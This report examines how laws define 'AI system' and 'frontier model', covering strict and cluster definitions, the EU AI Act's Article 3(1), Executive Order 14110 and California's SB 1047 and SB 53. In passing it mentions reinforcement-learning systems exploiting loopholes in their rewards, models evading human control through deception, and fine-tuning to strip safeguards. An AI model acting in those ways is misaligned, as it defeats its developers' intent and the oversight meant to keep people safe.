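# Strict and cluster definitions of AI systems and frontier models in law

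## What a legal definition does, and two ways to write one

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to state which systems and models it covers. Legislators usually do this in two steps. One provision makes the law apply to, say, "AI systems", and another, the legal definition, states what an AI system is. Together they set what the law regulates, which Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls its material scope. Whom the law binds, where it applies and from when are separate questions.

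Definitions matter a lot in this field because many AI laws impose their duties in advance. In an ordinary accident case, a court decides who was at fault after somebody has been hurt. The European Union's AI Act instead requires the developers of certain powerful models to assess and reduce the risks of those models, whether or not a given model has ever hurt anyone. Company law works in a similar way. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* exempts most small companies from having their accounts audited, so whether a company needs an audit usually depends on whether it meets the definition of "small", however well or badly it keeps its books.

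A vague definition therefore does harm even if no case ever reaches a court. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how some companies comply with rules that do not bind them, others break rules they did not know applied, and the public gets less protection and more litigation. Schuett derives six requirements for a good legal definition, mostly from constitutional principles in the EU and the United States. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, easy to apply and able to survive technical change. These requirements conflict, and much of the disagreement about AI definitions is over which to give up.

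### Strict definitions

A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet to belong to a category. A sufficient condition is enough, by itself, to put a thing in the category. If every elephant has a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant, and being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk. Some conditions are both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of Cockneys, who by tradition are all and only the people born within earshot of the bells of Bow church in London.

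A strict definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Under England's *Theft Act 1968*, for example, theft means dishonestly appropriating property that belongs to someone else, with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. Someone who takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking but means to return it on Monday lacks that intention and has not committed theft, however dishonestly they acted. A defendant who meets every condition cannot escape liability by showing that they had no hope of gain, which the Act expressly makes irrelevant.

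A strict definition can still contain unclear conditions, because "strict" describes only how the conditions combine. Five further sections of the Theft Act explain its definition, but people can still disagree about whether a particular act was dishonest. A strict definition of an AI system can likewise include one or two required elements that nobody can apply with confidence.

### Cluster definitions

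A cluster definition covers a thing that has enough of a set of properties, most or all of which are individually optional. Philosophers have discussed the idea, from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on words that pick out families of cases to Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds, but legislators and judges use it without any philosophy. Cluster definitions come in three forms.

The simplest is a counting rule, which requires at least *k* of *n* listed properties. *Part 15 Accounts and reports* of the Companies Act uses one to define a small company. The company must satisfy at least two of three limits: turnover of no more than £15 million, a balance sheet total of no more than £7.5 million, and no more than 50 employees. Consider three invented companies:

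- a trading firm with £40 million of turnover, £3 million of assets and 12 staff
- a cleaning firm with £6 million of turnover, £1 million of assets and 200 staff
- a landlord with £2 million of turnover, £60 million of assets and 4 staff

All three are small. Each breaks a different limit, so there is no limit that all three satisfy.

A weighted score gives each property a number of points, so the drafter can treat some properties as more important than others, which a counting rule cannot do. Suppose a law gave a model three points for a very large training run, two for a high result on a test of hacking skill, one for having more than a million users and one for being available for anyone to download, and covered every model with four points or more. A model with a very large training run would be covered if it had any one of the other properties, while a model without one would need all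 three.

With an open list, a decision-maker weighs the relevant factors case by case. American courts have long used this method to decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) surveys the variants. One federal test starts from the employer's right to control the work and adds 12 secondary factors; the US tax authority lists 20. Another federal test includes factors such as the worker's skill, the permanence of the relationship and the worker's chance of profit or loss. No factor is decisive or has a fixed weight, and a court considers all the circumstances, including unlisted ones.

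In *Dynamex*, the court compared a strict definition with the open one for the same category of worker, and chose the strict one for the state's rules on wages and hours. Under the "ABC" test that it adopted, a worker is an independent contractor only if the hiring business proves that the worker is free of its control, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker has an established independent trade of that kind. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test* illustrates the second condition with a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop, whose work is outside the shop's usual business, and a cake decorator who works regularly for a bakery, whose work is part of the bakery's. According to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*, the open test still applies where a court finds that the ABC test cannot.

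### Rewriting a cluster rule

Cluster definitions that use counting rules or weighted scores have necessary and sufficient conditions, as strict definitions do, so the presence of such conditions does not distinguish them from strict definitions.

Take the small-company rule, and let A stand for the turnover limit, B for the balance sheet limit and C for the limit on employees. "At least two of A, B and C" is equivalent to:

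(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Logicians call a formula of this shape a disjunction of conjunctions because it joins several groups with "or" and the members of each group with "and". Every company that satisfies the formula is small and no other company is, so the formula as a whole is both necessary and sufficient, although none of A, B and C is either. Each of them is what the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in an analysis of causes quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The turnover limit, for example, is not sufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the pair "A and B". That pair is sufficient but unnecessary, because a company can also qualify through another pair.

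The invented points system can be written out the same way. The smallest combinations that reach four points are a large training run and a high hacking score; a large training run and many users; a large training run and free download; and a high hacking score, many users and free download. The choice of weights can turn a cluster rule into a strict one in a way that is easy to miss. If the drafter gives the training run five points and sets the cut-off at five, the other properties together reach only four, so the definition depends only on the size of the training run.

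The number of combinations grows quickly. Two of three gives 3 groups, five of nine gives 126, and ten of twenty gives 184,756. Writing "at least ten of the following" is therefore more practical than listing every group, and the two forms are logically equivalent.

The ABC test defines a contractor strictly, by three required conditions. An employee is then any worker who fails at least one of them, so the test's definition of an employee looks like a cluster definition with a one-of-three rule.

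Nobody can write out in advance all the combinations of factors that will succeed under an open list, because a court may add a factor or give an existing one more weight. Lawyers can work out from past decisions which combinations have succeeded, but a new case may depend on a circumstance that was absent from all those decisions.

Definitions therefore differ in two ways that matter. A definition may require a single set of properties or permit many sets, and its list of properties may be open or closed, meaning that the drafter has fixed its contents and weights. These differences are independent enough to need separate arguments. A reason to allow several ways to qualify does not by itself justify letting a regulator add new ones, and complaints that open lists are unpredictable do not apply to the rule for small companies, whose list is closed.

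### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any of these definitions can cover too much or too little. Schuett, following earlier work on regulation, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. He finds both faults in existing definitions of AI. Defining AI as the ability to achieve goals in the world covers harmless game-playing programs. It also leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal, even though a regulator would want to cover it.

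The two errors are connected. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models could do the kind of harm a law is meant to prevent, and that the law covers every model above some threshold on a single scale.

| Where the line stands | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered (over-inclusion) | Dangerous models missed (under-inclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Middle | 15 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
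| Low | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Moving the line reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, the drafter needs a measure that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones, or a second property to use alongside the first. Requiring both properties can only shrink the category, while accepting either one can only enlarge it. Successive drafts of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used both approaches. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that an early draft offered a performance test as an alternative to a training threshold, and that the final draft replaced this test with a minimum cost that a model had to exceed in addition to the threshold.

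### Targets, proxies and training compute

Lawmakers care about one property, the target, and often have to measure another, the proxy. Sometimes the two are nearly the same. American law limits the lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million, and lead is itself the poison. More often they differ. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions the American rule that singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets for closer supervision. The assets are a proxy for the damage that a bank's collapse would do to everyone else.

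For AI safety, the target is a set of safety-relevant properties, meaning the capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and conditions of use that determine how much harm a model or system can do. These are hard to measure, and some do not exist until late in a model's life. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate the size of a training run before it begins, but can test the model only once it exists and observe its effects on the public only after release. A rule about how to conduct training therefore has to depend on something the developer knows before training starts.

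That is a large part of the appeal of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A current AI model contains a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly in response to data. Each adjustment takes many additions and multiplications. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one such step of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, with a capital S, which measures hardware speed in operations per second. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second would need about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^25 operations, and nearly four months to reach 10^26. The EU presumes that general-purpose models above 10^25 carry systemic risk, and several US laws set a threshold at 10^26. Training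 compute excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer its users, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such thresholds, finds none that attaches a duty to that later use.

Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for the risk it poses. A definition can instead use capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that perform no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. Somebody has to choose and run those tests, which is harder than adding up operations and impossible before the model exists.

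According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a compute threshold makes sense only if regulators can get reliable figures, the threshold separates more dangerous systems from less dangerous ones, and it continues to do so. The last condition is hard to meet. The same paper gives a doubling time of about six months for the training compute of frontier systems. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the American threshold is only ten times the European one.

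The rest of this report addresses two questions. The first is whether the definitions now in AI laws can specify the safety-relevant properties, either directly or through a reliable proxy. The second is whether cluster definitions, closed or open, would do this better.

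## The legal definition of an AI system

Most definitions of an AI system in regulations and standards derive from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, wrote in 2019. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traced them back to the OECD after a search of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. The European Union's AI Act is the most important law to use the OECD's wording.

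### From the OECD to the AI Act

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions, reproduces the 2019 text. That text defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, for "human-defined objectives". A second sentence added that AI systems operate with "varying levels of autonomy".

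Member countries approved a revision in November 2023, which the OECD (2024) explained in a memorandum the following March. Objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", so the definition also covered goals that a system learns in training without anyone writing them down. The system now had to infer how to generate its outputs. The revision added "content" to the list of outputs. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier had prompted lawmakers to check again that their definitions covered programs that write text or make images. The revision also mentioned adaptiveness, because some systems keep changing after release, as a voice recogniser does when it adjusts to its owner's voice. It reworded the sentence on autonomy because the OECD worried that readers would take "varying levels" to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time, when it had meant that autonomy differs between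 systems.

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act follows most of the revised text but keeps the old phrase about varying levels of autonomy. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude every system with a fixed level of autonomy, which nobody intends. Recital 12, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, avoids this result by requiring only some degree of independence from human involvement.

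The amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, appear to have left the definition unchanged. *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, September 2026) discusses the amendments and still quotes Article 3(1) in its original wording. Recital 12 has not changed since the EU adopted the Act. The amendments the paper describes mainly concern how the Act fits with laws on particular products, such as medical devices.

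### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and adopted the final version in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

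| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | Required? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Yes | No software |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Yes | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | No | Nothing |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes | Very little, as either kind is enough |
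| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Yes | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes | Very little, as the list only gives examples |
| Influence | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes | Very little, as potential influence is enough |

Because of the word "may", a system can lack adaptiveness and still qualify, so deleting that element would not change which systems the definition covers. Article 3(1) is therefore a strict definition with six required elements and one optional element. The law firm Linklaters asks in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”* whether adaptiveness might still count as evidence that something is AI, and notes that the Commission does not address the point.

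Some of the Commission's advice makes the definition look less strict. It says that an element may be present only while developers build a system, or only once people use it. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and asks authorities to consider all seven elements. Villalobos-Quesada points out that Article 3(1) joins its elements with "and", but that neither the Act nor the Commission explains how to treat a system that meets only some of them. An authority that weighed the elements against each other would be applying a test closer to the open lists that American courts use to decide who is an employee.

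Four of the required elements exclude very little. As Villalobos-Quesada shows, spell checkers, tax calculators and appointment schedulers can all run on machines, have objectives and produce outputs that influence an environment. Only the autonomy and inference requirements could exclude them.

The autonomy requirement also excludes little software. According to the Commission, a program is autonomous enough if a person types in the input and the program then produces an output that nobody controls by hand or specifies exactly. A tax calculator meets this test. Linklaters objects that most computer programs run without further intervention once written, and gives the word processor in which it wrote its note as an example. That leaves inference to separate AI from ordinary software.

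### What it means to infer

Article 3(1) requires an AI system to infer *how* to generate its output. This is a stricter test than inferring the output itself, which any program that computes an output from an input can be said to do. For example, a programmer might supply a junk email filter's method by writing a rule that sends every message containing "free money" to the junk folder. In a trained filter, a machine derives the method from thousands of messages that people labelled as junk or not junk, by finding which features go with which label. The Commission gives a trained filter of this kind as an example of an AI system.

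Recital 12 supports this reading by describing inference partly as the ability to derive models or algorithms from data. It also complicates the reading, because it names both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that make inference possible. In the latter, people encode facts and rules about a subject, and the program draws conclusions from them. Yet the same recital excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons", and it requires inference to go beyond basic data processing.

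The Commission lists four groups of software that fall outside the definition:

- software that speeds up or approximates established methods of mathematical optimisation, including a system that uses machine learning to share out a satellite's bandwidth
- basic data processing, such as filtering a database or charting past sales without recommending anything
- classical heuristics, which are problem-solving rules that do not depend on learning from data
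- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average

The Commission's reasons for these exclusions are hard to find in the Act. It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. It concedes that some simple prediction software may technically use machine learning, but excludes that software because of its performance. Villalobos-Quesada replies that nobody has stated what level of performance would bring such a system within the definition. Linklaters finds it odd to exclude optimisation when many AI tools only solve optimisation problems. It also thinks that certain weather models are excluded because of their purpose rather than their technology. Article 3(1) does not mention a system's age, performance or purpose, and guidelines cannot amend it, so a court could disregard all three.

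### Five hard cases

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as Java, into instructions that a computer can run. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, place a typical compiler outside the definition, however complex its logic, because it follows translation rules that its programmers wrote and does not infer how to decide its outputs. Recital 12 is an obstacle to this view because it refers to logic-based approaches that work from a "symbolic representation of the task". A compiler arguably does this, and Hermanns and colleagues accept that one could argue the same of every program ever written. They therefore prefer a narrower reading based on the word "how", under which a system must infer how to decide its outputs. A compiler could still qualify if its developers had trained a model to choose among ways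 of speeding up the code, although the Commission's exclusion for optimisation might then apply.

**Hand-written expert systems**, which apply specialists' knowledge written down as rules, are harder to classify. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) gives the example of MYCIN, a program developed in 1972 that made diagnoses from blood tests at least as accurately as doctors. The Commission names early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI. But people wrote all of MYCIN's medical rules, and Recital 12 excludes systems on that ground. One could answer that the doctors supplied only separate rules and the program selected which ones to chain together for each patient, but plenty of ordinary software also combines rules this way. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining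 how they differ from the ones it counts as AI.

Hermanns and colleagues try to find the boundary of the definition using the example of a program that decides asylum claims. They count the program as AI if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies rules that people wrote. A program that used logic to work out a method of deciding, and then applied it, would also be AI, but they doubt that such a program can exist, and the logicians they informally asked did not support the idea. Only the learned program would fall under the Act, even if a hand-written one refused the same applicant with the same consequences.

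Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum. It might estimate the rent of a flat from its floor area and its distance from the city centre:

rent = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × area + *b*₂ × distance

The software chooses the weights *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ that bring the formula closest to the rents in a set of examples, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. This looks like inference under the wording of Recital 12, since the software derives a model from data. But the Commission mentions "linear or logistic regression methods" in its exclusion for optimisation. Villalobos-Quesada thinks the Commission probably meant software that makes regression run faster, not regression itself.

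Villalobos-Quesada tests the definition on SPIDeRR, a system that estimates the probability of several rheumatic diseases from an online questionnaire. It uses logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum *z* through the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Researchers chose the variables, and training set the weights. In use, the system would apply a fixed formula that a person could work out by hand. SPIDeRR therefore shows inference and some autonomy during development, but little or none of either in use. The Commission's view that an element of the definition need not be present in both phases suggests that SPIDeRR is an AI system, but Villalobos-Quesada finds it difficult to reach a firm answer.

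No obvious line separates regression from the clearer cases on either side, simple averages and neural networks. A linear regression with no input variables predicts the average of past cases, which the Commission excludes as simple prediction. Adding variables one at a time turns it into a more useful model. A basic unit in a neural network computes much the same thing as a logistic regression, and developers can connect as many units as they like. Article 3(1) does not state where in this series AI begins.

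The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax. The program looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest replies. Its programmers write the scoring formula, for instance nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The Commission excludes the program because it needs no prior learning from data. Yet the Commission also lists searching among the ways knowledge-based systems reason, and a minimax program searches using encoded knowledge of chess. If the developers replaced the handwritten formula with one that a neural network had learned, the program would probably qualify as an AI system, even though it would still only play chess.

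A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, is comparatively easy to classify. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and nobody writes down most of the patterns it learns. The Commission cites language models as an example of machine learning and text as an example of generated content. Any doubt is about whether the model is a "system" by itself or only part of one.

In all five cases, the answer depends on how developers made the software. Article 3(1) takes no account of safety-relevant properties such as a system's capabilities and safeguards.

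### Whether the breadth matters

Linklaters thinks that no "bright line" is possible between AI and very complex ordinary software, and compares the definition to an elephant, which people recognise when they see it. The firm also suggests that the lack of a clear boundary may not matter much. The Act's main duties concern prohibited practices, high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so the developer of a harmless program that counts as an AI system will usually have nothing to do. Linklaters adds that the technology needed for the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

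The list of high-risk uses is a good answer to over-inclusion but does not help with under-inclusion, because it applies only to software that already counts as an AI system. A program that decides asylum claims by handwritten rules is therefore not covered, however much harm its mistakes do. Hermanns and colleagues read the Act this way and note that some legal scholars want it to cover complex rule-based systems, which can be as opaque as learned ones.

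High-risk uses do not always need sophisticated technology. Lenders have long used logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Villalobos-Quesada cites an association of credit-data companies among the groups disputing whether logistic regression is AI. For a lender, the answer could determine whether the high-risk duties apply.

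Vagueness can also lead developers of simple statistical tools to comply needlessly. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has seen overly cautious readings of the definition, and that a Dutch non-governmental organisation advises others to "err on the side of caution".

### Defining the source of the risk instead

Schuett argues that lawmakers should stop using the term "AI" to set the scope of a law, because no definition of it can meet his six requirements. One requirement, that a definition not be over-inclusive, comes from the EU principle of proportionality, under which measures must not go further than necessary to achieve their purpose. Another, precision, comes from the principle of legal certainty and from the American vagueness doctrine, under which a law is defective if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

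For Schuett, the first problem with the term "AI" is its breadth. It covers programs that play games, write text and diagnose eye disease, and these pose very different risks. Definitions that refer to human intelligence are vague because people disagree about what intelligence is, and definitions that refer to goals replace one difficult word with another. Schuett acknowledges that courts regularly deal with imprecise words, but replies that some terms are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that judges would face the same problem if the definition were left to them.

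He proposes that lawmakers identify the risk they want to reduce and then define whatever causes it. The cause may be a technique. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, can produce systems that exploit loopholes in the way their developers specified the reward. It may be a use, such as facial recognition by the police. Or it may be a capability, such as the ability to move physical objects or to make decisions with legal effects. Schuett scored the approaches himself and calls his scores subjective. "Yes" means that a definition of that kind meets the requirement:

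| Requirement | Definitions of AI | By technique | By use | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Defining systems by their use handles several of the hard cases better than Article 3(1) does. A law on "software that decides asylum claims" would cover both the learned program and the handwritten one. A law on software that estimates the probability of disease would cover SPIDeRR whether or not logistic regression counts as inference. Neither law would cover the chess program or the compiler.

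Schuett recommends combining the approaches. His example is a law covering facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and rely on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples. But each added requirement narrows the law, and every approach already fails his test for under-inclusion on its own. Under his example, a police force could avoid the law by buying a system trained without labels. Covering systems that use any one of several listed techniques would help prevent this.

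The proposal works less well for general-purpose models, because their developers cannot know everything that customers will use them for. Hermanns and colleagues describe how the EU originally meant to regulate AI with a limited number of purposes, and added rules on general-purpose AI after language models it had not anticipated appeared in late 2022. Schuett had expected definitions by use to be less helpful for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. He wrote that lawmakers might have to rely on capabilities instead, and suggests "recursive self-improvement", which he defines as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. Depending on what counts as an agent, that could cover a spam filter that keeps learning from its user's corrections.

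His high scores for capabilities are also partly due to his examples. A robot either can move objects or cannot, but skill at hacking comes in degrees, so a law that relied on it would need a test and a pass mark.

Schuett called the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act an "empty shell", because the proposal's scope depended on a list of techniques and a list of high-risk uses. The final Act keeps a list of uses but replaces the list of techniques with a requirement that the system infer. The definition of an AI system therefore affects the Act's scope more than it did in the draft he criticised.

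### American definitions

Cavello and colleagues sort the definitions in American law and in proposed bills into four families, two of which begin with foreign texts. The oldest comes from a defence act that Congress passed in 2018. It gives five descriptions of artificial intelligence, including systems that improve when exposed to data and systems that solve tasks requiring human-like planning. A system has to meet only one of the five, so this is a cluster definition. It would probably cover linear regression and the minimax chess program. Mark Dalton, writing in the handbook, explains that the breadth suited the Department of Defense, which needed to coordinate programmes and justify budgets. He thinks it causes problems when lawmakers reuse the definition for regulation, which requires more precision.

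A second family of definitions is based on the OECD's. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 combines the OECD's 2019 wording with three required functions. The system must perceive an environment, turn what it perceives into models through automated analysis, and use those models to form options. The expert system MYCIN would have difficulty meeting the second requirement, because doctors and programmers built its model by hand. It would probably still count as AI under the 2018 act, because it solves a task requiring human-like cognition.

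The definitions closest to Schuett's proposal derive from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill that Congress did not pass. The bill defines an "automated decision system" by the decisions the software affects, not by its technology. Eleanor Tursman observes in the handbook that definitions of this type needed no updating after ChatGPT, whereas the OECD had to revise its own. Such definitions suit laws about decisions on loans or jobs, but a law about dangerous models has to apply to the developer before anyone has put the model to a particular use.

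The fourth family of definitions covers general-purpose AI and begins with the EU's. These definitions apply to models, and the difference between a model and a system is unclear.

### Models and systems

In everyday technical use, the model is the trained part and the system is the product around it. Hermanns and colleagues describe GPT-4 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that contained it. The AI Act imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models but never defines "AI model", and the Commission's guidelines don't address the difference between models and systems. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, and 43 of AI models. In 2022 the OECD described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that a system uses to produce outputs.

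The boundary of an AI system can determine who is responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese court that convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because components they had added led the model to produce the material. In another dispute, Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was neutral and separate from its database of up to three billion images. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law.

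Under one proposed definition, a model built on today's neural networks consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system consists of the model and other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Skill at hacking can then be part of the model, while a separate filter that blocks requests for help with hacking is part of the system. The same model can therefore be much more dangerous in one product than in another, so a law that requires tests of "the model" has to state whether the filters should be on.

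SB 53, a law on frontier models that California enacted in September 2025, blurs the distinction between models and systems. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" and continues with the OECD's language about autonomy, objectives and inference. This makes a model a kind of system, but other provisions treat the two as different things. For example, SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute, which makes sense only if the other software is not part of the model.

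The confusion has little effect on which models SB 53 covers, because its definition of an AI model is only the first of three steps. A "foundation model" is an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Very few models exceed that threshold, and any that do almost certainly meet the OECD's description of AI.

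## The frontier model defined by training compute

The American threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined by what they could do and, separately, by the compute used to train them. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that keep the compute figure but omit dangerous capabilities from the definition.

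### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

The capability definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces in full, had five conditions, all of them required:

- training on "broad data"
- general use of self-supervision, in which a model learns from raw data, for instance by predicting the next word, without labels from people
- "at least tens of billions of parameters"
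- applicability "across a wide range of contexts"
- "high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or the potential to reach that performance after easy modification

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. It introduced these examples with "such as", so other tasks could also qualify.

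This definition came closer to naming the safety-relevant properties than any later American one. It was written to cover models even if their developers had released them with technical protections against the dangerous uses. But the terms "high levels", "serious risk" and "easily modified" are vague. The size requirement was precise, but it would have excluded a model with five billion parameters even if that model could help a novice make a pathogen.

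The order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for the reporting duty, and supplied a compute definition to use in the meantime. That definition covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It also covered models trained mainly on biological sequence data, meaning the strings of letters that record the make-up of DNA or proteins, if their training took more than 10^23. If *C* is the number of operations and *B* is the condition that the data are primarily biological, a company had to report when:

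*C* > 10^26 or (*B* and *C* > 10^23)

Mentioning integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, kept the choice of number format from affecting the result.

The capability and compute definitions covered different models, and only the compute definition determined who had to report. A small biological model could exceed 10^23 operations but lack the tens of billions of parameters that the capability definition required. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might have met the capability definition by being excellent at hacking, but it would have stayed below the reporting threshold.

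No model on the market had reached 10^26 when Biden issued the order, according to *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. The commentary identifies Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first to pass that figure. Trump had revoked the order by then, but the reporting duty had already had some effect because it also applied to companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model.

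### SB 1047, first with "or" and then with "and"

California's SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". In the version that the state senate passed in May 2024, a model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or enough computing that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have judged performance with commonly used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks.

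The performance test was meant to keep the law from going out of date. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, and a compute threshold alone would miss the resulting models. The test would have been awkward to apply, though, because no developer had released a model above 10^26 operations by the end of 2024. The test also fixed the required performance at its 2024 level, so the category would have grown every year as ordinary models reached that level.

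Companies objected that SB 1047 would hold back innovation, and legislators replaced its performance test with a cost floor. The final text, given in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training.

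Three invented models show the difference. All three perform at least as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations | Cost | 10^26 alone | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and expensive | 2 × 10^26 | $250 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Small and efficient | 4 × 10^25 | $50 million | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
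| Large, trained after prices fell | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The May version's performance test adds efficient models to the category, and the final version's cost floor removes cheap ones. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the test as protection against under-inclusion and the floor as protection against over-inclusion.

The cost floor would have made no difference at first. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is one dollar per 10^18 operations. As long as computing costs more than that, any model above the compute threshold is also above the cost floor. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost floor, and at 10 cents it would need 10^27. The effective compute threshold would therefore have risen as computing became cheaper, without anyone amending the number in the bill,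 although the bill did adjust the dollar amount for inflation.

The final version also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Because this rule defined one covered model in terms of another, it could apply again when the fine-tuned model was itself fine-tuned.

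A copy of a model that someone fine-tuned with less computing was supposed to count as a "covered model derivative", and the bill required the original developer to take reasonable care over the risks of derivatives. But in AGORA's text of the bill, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives also contains the $10 million floor. Read literally, the clause excludes a model that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove its safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the bill required developers to assess the risks of later modifications and expressly included the removal of safeguards among those modifications. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody had to interpret the clause.

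### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, which California enacted a year later, uses only the 10^26 threshold for foundation models, with no performance test or cost floor. It also drops the lower threshold for biological data. Even a very large model trained only on protein sequences would probably fall outside the law, because a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set and designed for general output.

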